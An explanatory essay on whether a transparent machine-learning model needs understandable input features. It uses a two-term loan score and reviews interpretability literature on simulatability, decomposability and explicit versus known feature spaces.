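# Does a transparent model need understandable input features?

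## Features, feature spaces and transparent models

In machine learning, a model is a rule that a computer fits to past cases and people then apply to new ones. The rule works on numbers that describe a case, called features, such as a patient's age or a borrower's income. Together, the features a model uses make up its feature space, in which each case is a point. A model is transparent to the degree that people can understand how it works.

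People discussing transparency tend to focus on a model's rule (how long it is, whether its owner has published it, whether an outsider could follow it) more than on its features. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) searched 19 leading conferences and journals from 2015 on and found 13,104 papers that mentioned both machine learning and features, and 106 that mentioned interpretable features or an equivalent phrase. Yet a lender could publish a credit model that fits on one line and leave readers with no idea what the model responds to, because its inputs have codes for names, come from long calculations, or were learned in training. People who ask whether such a model is transparent often conflate whether anyone can follow the rule with whether anyone can understand what the rule is about.

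### From raw data to a prediction

Take a lender with a loan application on the desk. The raw data are the records the lender holds: say, a year of salary deposits, plus the date each monthly payment fell due and the date the money arrived. Someone at the lender writes a small calculation that adds up the deposits and divides by a thousand, which gives 40. Another calculation compares the two dates for each month and counts the months when the money came late, which gives 2. The applicant is now the point (40, 2) in a feature space of two dimensions, and the lender can apply a model such as this one:

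s = 0.5 − 0.02 × (income in thousands) + 0.3 × (late payments last year)

A higher score means a higher risk of default. This applicant scores 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.3. The score is not a probability, since it can be negative (someone with an income of 50 and no late payments gets −0.5). But anyone can work it out on paper and see that one late payment raises it as much as 15,000 of extra income lowers it.

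The example is simplified but not far-fetched. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, which uses a fixed curve to convert a weighted sum of this kind into a probability. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) lists the number of late payments as one of the features.

Even a simple feature such as a count of late payments involves choices that the finished formula does not show. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016), a public file on 30,000 card holders in Taiwan, gives a repayment status for each of six months, from −1 for payment on time, through 1 for a one-month delay, to 9 for a delay of nine months or more. A count of late payments records how often a client was late but not how long the delays were. Someone also has to decide whether a payment that is one day overdue counts as late.

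Developers usually go further than counting and adding. Feature vectors, the lists of numbers that go into a model, "seldom use the dataset's raw values", as Google's *Numerical data*, a unit of its machine learning course, puts it. Three transformations come up again and again:

- One-hot encoding replaces a category with one yes/no column for each possible value, so that "renting" becomes a 1 in the column for renting and a 0 in the columns for owning and lodging.
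- Standardisation subtracts a feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that among applicants who average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, an income of 40 becomes −0.5.
- Principal component analysis replaces the original features with weighted sums of them, uncorrelated with one another, and picks the weights so that the first few sums hold as much of the variation in the data as possible.

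These transformations are useful for fitting the model, but they aren't meant to make it easier for people to read. Many linear models accept only numbers, so categories have to be converted into numeric columns. Features are standardised because one whose values vary far more than the rest can dominate training. *Preprocessing data*, a manual page for the popular programming library scikit-learn, gives this reason.

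### The same score without its names

Now suppose the lender prints the rule like this:

s = 0.5 − 0.02·x1 + 0.3·x2

The arithmetic has not changed, so anyone given the values 40 and 2 will still get 0.3, and the predictions are as accurate as before.

With the names in place, the applicant could check the 2 against their own bank statements and complain if the lender had miscounted. They could also see that a year of prompt payment would take 0.6 off the score. An outsider could see that income lowers the risk, as most people would expect, and would have questioned a plus sign there. None of this is possible with only x1 and x2, and nobody could tell whether the rule is lawful. The printed rule fits the Taiwanese file equally well, where X1 is the amount of credit and X2 is the client's sex, coded 1 for men and 2 for women. Read that way, the rule gives a woman a score 0.3 higher than a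 man with the same amount of credit.

Lipton describes a model, trained to predict death from pneumonia, that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthmatics more aggressively and so fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given those patients low priority. A doctor can catch this mistake because the feature is called "asthma", but would have no reason to question a negative weight on a feature called "x7".

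### Four ways a feature can be opaque

The simplest way to make a feature opaque is to withhold its name, and some real datasets come without names. Quinlan (1987), in *Credit Approval*, published 690 credit card applications with 15 features called A1 to A15. To protect confidentiality, meaningless symbols replace both the names and the values, so that A4 is u, y, l or t. A model fitted to this file could be a single rule, such as "approve if A9 is t", and readers would still learn almost nothing from it. Codes do little harm when there is a key to them. Zytek and colleagues use x12 as their example of an unreadable feature name, but in the Taiwanese file anyone can look up X12, which happens to be the bill for September 2005.

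A feature can also be opaque because its formula is complicated, even when the developer hides nothing. MIT's *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a decision tree, a chain of yes/no questions, that predicts house prices in California. Its questions are about principal components, each of which mixes the original facts about a block of houses. This makes the picture of the tree close to useless to a reader, although trees are supposed to be among the easiest models to read. Milder cases depend on who is reading. A standardised income of −0.5 means little to a borrower, and the logarithm of humidity may mean something to a meteorologist but nothing to most other people.

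Principal components only partly fit the category of engineered features, meaning those that come from a transformation people chose. People choose the method, but the data determine the weights (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*). Components can also be understandable, at least in easy cases such as Jolliffe and Cadima's example of nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variation, and all its weights have the same sign, so it amounts to the overall size of the tooth. The second contrasts length with height and width, and they interpret it as an aspect of shape.

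Learned features go further, because training produces them and no person specifies them. Credit scoring already uses them on a large scale. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the digital bank Nubank that predicts whether a customer will fall seriously behind on payments. The existing model used 291 features, some of them handmade summaries of transactions, such as average spending over a period. The new system takes the transactions themselves and encodes each one as the direction of the payment, one of 21 size bands, the date and the text of the description. A neural network first trains on predicting what comes next in a customer's history, and then on predicting default. It turns the history into a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in the larger of the two versions compared.

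Adding those numbers raised the model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter) by 1.25% relative to the old model, and the bank now uses the system for more than 100 million customers. Braithwaite and colleagues also report that they lost no performance when they dropped 90% of the handmade transaction features that the learned ones had made redundant. Average spending has a meaning that a customer could dispute, but nobody has named the 1,024 numbers, even though they are computed entirely from readable dates, amounts and shop names. Nubank's full model is far from simple, but a lender could build a two-term score from numbers like these, and the rule would be as short as the one for income and late payments.

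Finally, some methods never write the features out. A kernel method starts from a function k that measures how similar two cases are. *Bridging the Gap Between Hyperdimensional Computing and Kernel Methods* (2026) gives its prediction for a new case x as a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the training cases, f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(xᵢ, x). The lender would compare the new applicant with every past applicant, multiply each similarity by that past applicant's weight and add up the results. The similarity function corresponds to a feature space, which is often enormous. Writing out each case's features in that space, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing would give the same number as k. The method is appealing because the computer can skip the lists. An inspector can look at the past applicants, their weights and the similarity function, but the program contains no column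 of these features to name.

### Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

So far, "transparent" has meant several things. The usual way to separate these meanings comes from Lipton, who asks whether people are supposed to understand the whole model, its components, or the procedure that trained it.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input data and the parameters and work through every calculation by hand in a reasonable time. Lipton admits that what counts as reasonable is subjective, but under this definition a model's size matters more than its type. A linear model with enough terms is not simulatable. Zytek and colleagues worked with a model that uses more than 400 features to screen reports of child abuse. It is a lasso regression, a linear model whose training penalises large weights and so tends to set some of them to zero. If most of the 400 features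 keep nonzero weights, a patient person could perhaps calculate the sum in an afternoon but could hardly hold it in mind.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton gives the example of a decision tree where a node corresponds to a plain description, such as all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Because the requirement explicitly covers inputs, it rules out some models with what he calls "highly engineered or anonymous features". Whether this requirement is fair is disputed.

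Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee that training a deep neural network would work on a new problem.

The two printings of the loan score differ only in decomposability, because only the named version has inputs that anyone can explain. Algorithmic transparency is the same for both, since the column names play no part in fitting the weights. Both are also simulatable, as long as somebody supplies the values of x1 and x2. This condition matters because a reader who starts from the pay slips and payment dates can calculate the named score, once they have settled what counts as late, but can't calculate the anonymous one.

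Some papers use these terms differently, and the differences matter when features are anonymous. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three notions as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable. The anonymous loan score looks like a counterexample, unless simulating a model includes understanding its inputs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, keeps the three labels but requires only that people can analyse a decomposable model's components independently. A linear model passes this test because each feature has its own weight. It passes even if the features are called x1 and x2, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two printings, as Lipton's stricter definition does.

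### Explanations after the fact

All three notions are about how a model works. Lipton distinguishes them from post-hoc explanations, which are given after a prediction and may reveal little or nothing about the mechanism. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that their file resembles those of several people who defaulted, or a program could highlight the part of an X-ray that most affected a diagnosis. People often explain their own decisions this way, without anyone knowing what went on in their brains. Such explanations can be useful, but they can also be plausible and wrong.

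A common form of post-hoc explanation is attribution, which divides a single prediction into contributions from each feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, distinguishes it from interpretability, which it defines as how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. For the loan score the division is easy. Compare the applicant with someone who has an income of 50 and no late payments and who therefore scores −0.5. The applicant's 0.3 is higher by 0.8, of which 0.2 comes from the lower income and 0.6 from the two late payments. (Against a reference person with an income of 40, the income would contribute nothing, so the choice of reference needs stating too.)

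A lender cannot make up for opaque features by attributing each decision to them. An attribution is a list of features with numbers beside them, so it is only as readable as the features. For the anonymous score, the lender's letter would list contributions of 0.2 from x1 and 0.6 from x2. The figures would be correct, but the applicant would not know what x2 meant, only that it was the main problem.

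## The arguments for and against requiring understandable inputs

Unreadable features spoil any explanation given after the fact, but this doesn't mean the model itself lacks transparency. Some researchers say a model with such features isn't transparent, however short its formula. Others think transparency concerns the method or the function, and that the meaning of the inputs is a separate question with its own name.

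### Reasons to require readable inputs

Lipton mentions the requirement almost in passing when defining decomposability. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the 2019 survey by Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, made it a rule ("cumbersome features will not fit the premise") and applied it to several types of model. Under this rule, a linear regression has to use variables that its users can understand. A decision tree counts as simulatable only if it is small and its features are easy to understand. A nearest-neighbour model, which predicts by a vote among the most similar past cases, keeps only its algorithmic transparency if its features are complex.

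The rule for trees also explains why the anonymous loan score is not a counterexample to the survey's nested levels. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues seem to count understanding a model's inputs as part of simulating it, so the anonymous score is neither simulatable nor decomposable. Their reason is that explanations are for an audience, which they include in their definition of explainability. They also cite a postulate of Ryszard Michalski, an early machine learning researcher, that people should be able to grasp each component of what a computer has learned as a single chunk and put it directly into natural language.

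Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, go furthest in requiring understandable inputs. They call an interpretable feature space a "main requirement" of an interpretable model, and they want each feature to have a meaning that users already know, so that users can trace a prediction back to attributes they recognise and check the reasoning against what they know about the subject. If the model uses transformed or learned features, they say people must either understand the transformation or have a way to map the result back to the original inputs.

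Requiring understandable features is a demanding standard. It assumes that someone can always supply them, an assumption Guidotti and colleagues state openly but don't defend. This is easy to believe for a table of patients with columns for age and lung capacity, but harder to believe for images or long transaction histories. If the assumption fails for some task, that task has no interpretable model under this requirement.

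Another reason comes from Lipton's discussion of European data protection rules, although he doesn't connect it to features. He writes that for people to contest automated decisions, the explanations they get must rest on falsifiable propositions. A count of late payments meets that condition, unlike a value for an unlabeled feature x2.

### Transparency without meaning

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019), Roscher, Bohn and colleagues call an approach transparent if its designer can describe and motivate how it gets its parameters from the training data and its predictions from new data. They argue that transparency depends largely on the method, not on the specific data. They use interpretability to mean presenting properties of the fitted model in terms that a human understands, which always involves the data. By these definitions, the anonymous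 loan score is transparent but hard to interpret.

Roscher and colleagues say that even a neural network is transparent as a model, because people can write down its structure and input-output relation mathematically. Almost any published model would meet that standard. They ask for more under design transparency, which requires the designer to be able to say why they chose each component. Neural networks often fail this requirement because designers tend to choose the number and size of the layers by rule of thumb.

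Roscher and colleagues concede that the type of attributes usually plays a role in design transparency. For example, a lender can give a reason for including late payments in a model, but someone who fits a model to Quinlan's file of coded credit card applications can justify including attribute A9 only by saying that it predicted well.

In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Räz (2024) offers the most careful version of the view that the meaning of the inputs is a separate matter. He distinguishes understanding *of* a model from understanding *with* a model. For example, a bank that uses its score to learn why people default is trying to understand default with the model. Räz sets this aside and asks only how well people grasp the function that the model computes, which he calls functional interpretability.

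On this view, linear models are easy to grasp for reasons unrelated to the names of their inputs. The function is a flat surface over the inputs. Each weight shows how strongly its input counts, and the contributions add up without interacting. The same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere. All of this holds for the anonymous loan score, so a reader who has never seen the names can tell that one more unit of x2 adds 0.3, whatever the value of x1. Räz also lists what makes models harder to grasp, and the list includes more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves in a single variable and more complicated interactions, but not inputs that nobody understands.

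In reply to Lipton, he accepts that engineered features can compromise interpretability and calls Lipton's arguments "valid in substance", but he treats them as arguments about understanding with the model. He starts with the function because nobody can ask why a model behaves as it does, or challenge its predictions, without some idea of what it predicts for which inputs.

That is a good argument about the order of work, but the classification seems too quick. A borrower who learns that x2 counts late payments learns what one of the function's inputs measures, but nothing yet about why people default or whether the score is accurate. This knowledge doesn't fit neatly on either side of Räz's distinction, and the borrower can't have it if the feature is anonymous.

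Other philosophers put more weight on this connection between model and world. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, review the work of Emily Sullivan. She argues that people's understanding from a model is usually limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of insight into how the model relates to the thing it models, rather than by ignorance of its inner workings. Her main case is a neural network that identifies melanoma. If she is right, a lender who publishes its formula but not the names of its inputs has withheld the more useful information. The claim is contested, including by Räz and Beisbart.

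### Newton's law without its names

The physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use different terms for a similar distinction in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They define "interpretability" as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and call it "primarily a feature of the form". "Explainability" is the ability to connect the model to existing knowledge of the field. They say Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its measured value or is 1.

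A model can be interpretable in this sense without being explainable. Astrophysicists describe the density of dark matter halos with simple formulas whose parameters they understand, yet they can't explain why the halos have that shape. Gambhir and colleagues think that models generally aren't explainable without being interpretable, because people have to identify some part or behaviour of a model before they can relate it to anything else.

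Their favourite example is less pure than it looks, though. They write that the structure of Newton's law alone is enough to predict closed orbits, without any data. Take the names off, and the law reads:

F = a·x1·x2 / x3²

A reader can still see that F drops to a quarter when x3 doubles. To infer orbits from the formula, the reader also has to know that x3 is a distance and F is an attractive force. Coulomb's law for electric charges has the same form, but two charges of the same sign repel each other and never orbit. So some of what Gambhir and colleagues credit to the structure comes from knowing what the letters stand for. Their own definition partly reflects this, since it includes what a function, or parts of it, represent.

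Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, accept a narrow meaning of "transparent" but deny that transparency is enough for understanding. They say understanding comes from a person reasoning about what is transparent, in a context that includes what that person already knows. Their example is a linear model with few terms trained on complex embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers like the ones at Nubank. They call this model inherently transparent, but say that it has lost its interpretability and that no form of reasoning helps much.

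They treat very large decision trees differently. A tree with thousands of branches is transparent but too big to understand. A person or a program can still pull out the few rules that apply to a given case, because when a readable model is too large, the published model contains everything needed to cut it down. With a short formula over embeddings, a reader can't learn from the formula what the embeddings mean. The size-based accounts miss this difference.

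### Readable names, unreliable weights

Lipton's definition requires understandable inputs, but he has reservations about the requirement. He writes that decomposability is popular but "we shouldn't accept it blindly", because the weights of a linear model can look intuitive and still change with the choice of features. In his example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

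Some invented numbers show how this happens. Take 100 frail people, of whom 80 are vaccinated, and 100 healthy people, of whom 20 are.

| Group | Vaccinated | Flu among vaccinated | Unvaccinated | Flu among unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 80 | 28 (35%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Healthy | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 29 (29%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

Within each group the vaccinated have a risk five percentage points lower. Over everyone together it is 13 points higher, because most of the vaccinated are frail. A linear model that knows only about vaccination fits these data as

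risk = 0.16 + 0.13 × vaccinated

while a model that also knows who is frail fits them as

risk = 0.10 − 0.05 × vaccinated + 0.30 × frail

Both models are tiny, and both use words that anyone understands. Yet somebody who read the first as medical advice would skip the vaccine.

Preprocessing, which Lipton also mentions, can mislead readers without changing a single prediction. In the loan score, income has a weight of −0.02 and late payments a weight of 0.3, so late payments look fifteen times as important. Now standardise income, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 as before. The same score becomes

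s = −0.5 − 0.4 × (standardised income) + 0.3 × (late payments last year)

The applicant with an income of 40 and two late payments still gets −0.5 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.3, but income now has the larger weight. Both versions are correct, because a weight can only be interpreted relative to the unit of its feature.

This shows that readable inputs are not sufficient for reading a model correctly. It may even count slightly against naming features, since nobody would take medical advice from a positive weight on x1. But it doesn't show that readable inputs are unnecessary. A doctor needs a feature's name to question the sign of its weight and ask for a better model, as with asthma in the pneumonia model. Readers likewise need to know what one unit is to correct for a change of scale.

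### Complexity in the features or in the function

Lipton's second doubt concerns the usual advice to prefer linear models to deep neural networks. He argues that the choice often involves trading one kind of transparency for another. A linear model has algorithmic transparency, but it often needs heavily engineered features to predict as well as a network, and it loses decomposability as a result. A deep network lacks algorithmic transparency but tends to work on raw or lightly processed inputs, which people can at least recognise. He cites his own work on clinical time series, where linear models could approach the performance of a recurrent network (one that reads a sequence step by step) only by losing decomposability.

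The lender faces the same choice. It could feed a network the dates and amounts of every payment. Or it could keep its weighted sum and replace the count of late payments with a more predictive feature, such as the slope of the logarithm of the monthly balance, multiplied by the share of payments that came more than ten days late. The formula would have the same form, with two terms, but a borrower who could follow the old score could not follow the new one.

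Lipton is right that the linear model gets too much credit here, but he also gives the network slightly too much. At best, a network on raw inputs is decomposable in its inputs, but not in its thousands or millions of weights. Some inputs, such as a heart rate or the date of a payment, are meaningful individually, but as Guidotti and colleagues point out, pixel values only make sense to people once they form shapes or objects. The trade-off also arises only where plain features would reduce accuracy, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

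Feature engineering can still move complexity from the formula into the features without removing it. Anyone who measures transparency by the length of the final formula will miss this.

### Hiding the names as a test

Comparing the two printed versions of the loan score can test all these positions at once. A published model can be written as a pair (f, N), where f is the function and N is the list of what x1, x2 and so on stand for. The named score is (f, N), and the anonymous score is the same f with an empty list. Both versions make the same calculations and come from the same training.

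Both printings are equally transparent under any notion of transparency that depends only on f and on how training produced it. So anyone who finds the anonymous score less transparent is using a notion that depends on something else.

| Notion | What it asks for | Does the anonymous score pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (Lipton) | A person can do every calculation in reasonable time | Yes, given the values of x1 and x2 |
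| Simulatability (Barredo Arrieta and colleagues) | The same, with features that people understand | No |
| Decomposability (both) | Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation | No, because of the inputs |
| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton) | People understand the training procedure | Yes |
| Model transparency (Roscher and colleagues) | Someone can write the model down mathematically | Yes |
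| Design transparency (Roscher and colleagues) | The designer can justify each component | Yes if the designer knows the names |
| Functional interpretability (Räz) | People grasp how outputs vary with inputs | Yes |
| Interpretability (Gambhir and colleagues) | People understand the model's structure | Largely |
| Explainability (Gambhir and colleagues) | People can connect the model to knowledge of the field | No |
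| Interpretable feature space (Guidotti and colleagues) | Users understand the features themselves | No |

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, base a formal definition of interpretability on a similar exercise with names. They start with a table of zeros and ones for a function with inputs X1 and X2 and output Y, without saying what the letters stand for. They then specify that X1 means the object is the digit one, X2 that it is red, and Y that it is even. For inputs (0, 0), the function gives Y = 1, which a user can translate as "even". The user can also translate the inputs first, as "not a one, not red", and then judge from their own knowledge of numbers whether the object is even. The function is interpretable to that user under that translation if both methods give the same answer for every possible input.

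One way to judge the risk of a loan applicant is to compute the score, 0.3, and translate it into "fairly risky". The other is to tell a loan officer that the applicant earns 40,000 and paid late twice, and ask for a judgement. The second way doesn't work if the feature names are removed, because the officer can't judge an applicant from being told that x2 is 2.

However, the definition is more permissive than this suggests. If the user is a clerk who calculates the score from the formula, rather than a loan officer, and the "translation" leaves x1 as x1, the two routes agree trivially and the anonymous score is interpretable to the clerk. Barbiero and colleagues accept something close to this when they say that any function is interpretable in principle, and that interpretability is relative to a user. They do rule out false names, because a sound translation has to stay true of the same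 objects. "Red" may become the Latin *rubrum* but not *unum*, which means "one", and x2 can't become "late payments" if it records the client's sex. But this condition doesn't seem to require names at all, so that requirement has to come from a decision about who the user is and what the user needs to do.

### How much of the dispute is about words

A good deal of it. Nobody in this debate would deny that a reader can compute the anonymous score, or claim that the reader knows what it responds to. They describe the situation in different terms:

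- For Lipton, the score is simulatable but not decomposable.
- For Roscher and colleagues, it is transparent but hard to interpret.
- For Gambhir and colleagues, it is largely interpretable but not explainable.
- For Sokol and Vogt, it is transparent but not comprehensible.

"Interpretable" is used in one of these descriptions for the property the model has and in another for the property it lacks. Usage can be inconsistent even within a single paper. Sokol and Vogt call the linear model on embeddings transparent, but later list understandable features under the transparency of a model's components.

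Beisbart and Räz remark that the words "interpretability" and "explainability" aren't what ultimately matters. They discuss a more radical proposal by the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who thinks people should spell out the goals that interpretability serves and pursue those directly. They think she reaches her conclusion too quickly, but her method works well on the loan score. An auditor who wants to confirm that the lender applied its published rule needs the formula and the two values. An applicant who wants to dispute the record, or a regulator looking for sex discrimination, needs to know what the values refer to. These needs don't depend on how transparency is defined. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a theoretical proposal, takes a similar approach. It treats alignment with human concepts as one premise of interpretability, alongside formal interaction and bounded reasoning,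 so a clear form cannot substitute for shared concepts.

Some of the disagreement is about substance rather than terminology, including whom the model has to be transparent to. Roscher and colleagues write about the designer, and the lender's designer knows what x2 is. Zytek and colleagues, who insist that models are "only as interpretable as their features", mostly have in mind people who make decisions with a model's help. They note that developers and theorists usually want to see the features as the model uses them, even if those features mean little to anyone else. The same printed score can therefore be transparent to the team that built it even if nobody it affects can understand it.

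The other issue is where the model begins, and here hiding the names settles nothing, because the test takes f as given. Imagine that a lender publishes this rule:

s = x1

Suppose a model has one input, x1, and one term, with no curves or interactions. It could hardly do better on any of Räz's four dimensions. But x1 is the output of a deep network that takes the applicant's entire transaction history as input. If features can be anything, every model can be written in this simple form, so a definition of transparency based only on form would count them all as equally transparent.

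Räz could fairly reply that the function to be understood runs from the transactions to the score, and that this function is enormous. This reply works without referring to the features' names. Gambhir and colleagues could give a similar answer. They hold that nobody can interpret a model without access to it, however simple it is, and a secret calculation of x1 could count as lack of access. So even those who tie transparency to form can object to hidden feature calculations, provided they count those calculations as part of the model.

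Doing so changes the loan score too. If the lender leaves x2 unnamed but publishes the code that compares each due date with the date the money arrived and counts the late months, a careful reader can work out what x2 is. The reader still has to know which column holds the due dates, so somebody must name the raw data. For learned features, publishing the code and naming the raw data may not be enough. Even if Nubank published every weight of its network and every transaction were readable, people might still be unable to say what the 517th number stands for.

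## What makes a feature space explicit and known

Being able to calculate a feature is different from knowing what it is about, as Nubank's 517th number shows. In this report, a feature space is explicit if someone can list every feature and calculate each one from the raw data by a stated rule. It is known if a stated audience can correctly say what each feature refers to.

Here are all four combinations, with loan officers as the audience:

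| | Known | Not known |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The count of late payments, with a published rule for lateness | A published hash code |
| Not explicit | A surveyor's rating of a house's condition, from 1 to 5 | Nubank's 1,024 numbers, as long as the bank keeps the network private |

A hash code is a number that a fixed rule produces from a piece of text, often to sort the text into a bucket. A simple rule gives each letter its position in the alphabet, adds the positions and keeps the remainder after dividing by 8. PHARMACY adds up to 85 and CASINO to 61, and both leave 5. A lender could publish this rule and use the number of payments in bucket 5 as a feature, and applicants could work out their own value by hand. But the feature would count payments to pharmacies and casinos together, along with payments to any other business whose name leaves 5, so it wouldn't measure anything in particular.

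The distinction is useful only if saying what a feature refers to means identifying something the audience could recognise without doing the calculation, as a borrower recognises a late payment. Saying that this feature refers to payments whose letters leave a remainder of 5 only repeats the rule.

The surveyor's rating is the reverse case. Buyers and lenders understand what a house's condition means, and most would agree that a leaking roof rules out a rating of 5. But nobody can write down the steps that lead from the house to a rating of 3, so a seller who disputes the rating can't recalculate it.

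Explicitness is a weak requirement, since a rule with a hundred million steps is still a stated rule. An explicit rule lets an auditor rerun the calculation and catch a lender who reports the wrong value, but the auditor may not learn anything from the value.

### Neither phrase has a settled definition

Researchers haven't agreed on what "explicit" or "known" means for a feature space, and those who use similar words often mean something else. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) often uses "explicit" to mean something like "readable", and applies it to whole models. It calls a support vector machine (a method that separates two groups of cases with a boundary) "potentially explicit" if it uses a simple linear kernel, and less explicit if it uses a more complex one.

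*Unsupervised Feature Construction for Improving Data Representation and Semantics* (2015) comes closer to the distinction. It objects that existing methods turn the original features into a new space that is "either hidden", for support vector machines, or "completely synthetic and incomprehensible to human readers", for principal component analysis. Unlike a hidden space, principal components are explicit, because anyone can print their weights, but often nobody knows what the components refer to. The paper instead builds new features by joining the ones users supplied with "and" and "not", such as "people and forest and not urban". Such features are both explicit and known, at least while the formulas stay short.

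In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, the philosophers Facchini and Termine distinguish access, link and semantic opacity. Access opacity roughly corresponds to a feature space that isn't explicit, and semantic opacity to one that isn't known. Facchini and Termine also hold that opacity depends on the context and on the users' purposes and characteristics.

Most of the literature discusses "interpretable" features or concepts instead of known ones, and researchers do not agree on what "interpretable" means either. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) say this directly about concepts in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*. For features, the best evidence is the literature review by Zytek and colleagues. Of the 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features, 47 did not elaborate, and only 30 gave even a brief definition or a way to measure interpretability.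 Forty-nine papers claimed to produce interpretable features, but only 18 of those said concretely what such a feature was.

The definitions they found don't agree much. Seven papers counted features as interpretable if people had selected or made them, or if they resembled such features. Four defined them by contrast with what neural networks or principal component analysis produce, and another four by their relation to abstract concepts. (The search looked for phrases such as "interpretable feature" and "understandable feature", so it would have missed work that only speaks of concepts.)

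Only one paper in the review directly measured how interpretable features are in a user study. Its researchers gave 35 people each feature's definition and formula, then asked them to calculate its value on new data. This is a reasonable test of whether a feature is explicit but a poor test of whether it is known, because a participant who can add and divide would calculate even the hash code correctly.

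### Where explanation may stop

One of the few formal conditions comes from Guidotti and colleagues. Every attribute must have an "atomic" meaning that needs no further explanation. It has to be clear to the model's user because it is "a practice established by usage". Columns such as age and salary normally qualify. For other kinds of data they look for the minimal interpretable unit, the smallest thing that people can understand and reason with:

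- In an image it is a region or object, such as the sky or a lesion.
- In a text it is a word or phrase, which rules out the word fragments and lists of numbers that language models compute with.
- In a time series it can be a single reading of a familiar quantity, such as a heart rate. If the series is long or noisy, it may have to be a trend, a repeating pattern or a peak.

The right unit also depends on the task and the context, and it can be as large as a whole case.

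Whether a feature is "atomic" has to depend on whether the audience treats it as one thing, not on whether it has parts. Body mass index is weight divided by the square of height, but doctors routinely use it as a single idea.

The condition also leads to a regress. Suppose the lender explains x2 as "late payments last year". An applicant asks what counts as late, and the lender answers that the money arrived after the due date. The applicant could then ask whether money arrives when it is sent or when the lender's bank books it, and whether "last year" means the calendar year or the past twelve months. Every answer contains words that someone could ask about, so no feature would qualify unless someone decided that the explanation could stop.

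Guidotti and colleagues let the explanation of features stop at established usage. That seems right, because people have to understand some words before anyone can explain others to them, but it raises the question of whose usage counts. They name the model's user. For a lender's model, that is the loan officer, although the applicant has the most reason to ask for an explanation.

Their own running example, a table for diagnosing Covid-19, has this problem. Its columns are lung capacity in litres, carbon monoxide in parts per million and the diffusion capacity of the lungs as a percentage. A lung specialist needs no explanation of a diffusion capacity of 82%, but a patient would want to know what it is 82% of. In their later example of how to read a linear model, the data has been standardised, so the patient has a lung capacity of 0.097, a value that no established usage covers.

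A familiar word can also mislead people. The "income" feature in the loan score is the sum of salary deposits, so it measures take-home pay. An applicant who earns 52,000 before tax and receives 40,000 might assume that "income" means pay before tax and conclude, without asking for an explanation, that the lender has the wrong figure. A lack of questions is therefore weak evidence that a feature is known.

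It is better to stop defining a term once the audience can apply it correctly to real cases, including awkward ones. Suppose a loan officer is shown a hundred payments and asked which ones the model counts as late. If the officer agrees with the code on nearly all of them, further definitions would add little for most purposes. This makes the endless chain of definitions less of a problem, because a test on cases has an end. It also takes the decision away from the designer, who is badly placed to judge what is obvious to other people.

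The other weak point is Guidotti and colleagues' assumption that someone can always find or build understandable units. These units must also carry the information the task needs, and nothing guarantees that they will. Without that requirement, the assumption is true but almost trivial, because anyone can compute understandable units such as the average brightness of an X-ray or the number of words in a review.

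Marconato and colleagues illustrate the gap with a ripe apple. Most people don't understand the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, so they use the idea of redness instead. A model that uses redness has a known feature, but it may miss whatever the apple's colour doesn't reveal. So the assumption can hold for one task and fail for another on the same data, and no definition can settle in advance which tasks it holds for.

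### Ten properties in place of one

Zytek and colleagues think "interpretable" is too imprecise a term for features, and they replace it with ten properties. They illustrate eight of them with an imaginary regression model that predicts a car's top speed from normalised data. In their example, "quality" is a composite of other features, and x12 is an arbitrary engineered feature that predicts well.

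| Property | Quality | Horsepower | Colour | Normalised horsepower | Colour is blue | x12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Human-worded | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Understandable | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Meaningful | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Abstract concept | ✓ | | | | | |
| Predictive | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Model-compatible | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model-ready | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

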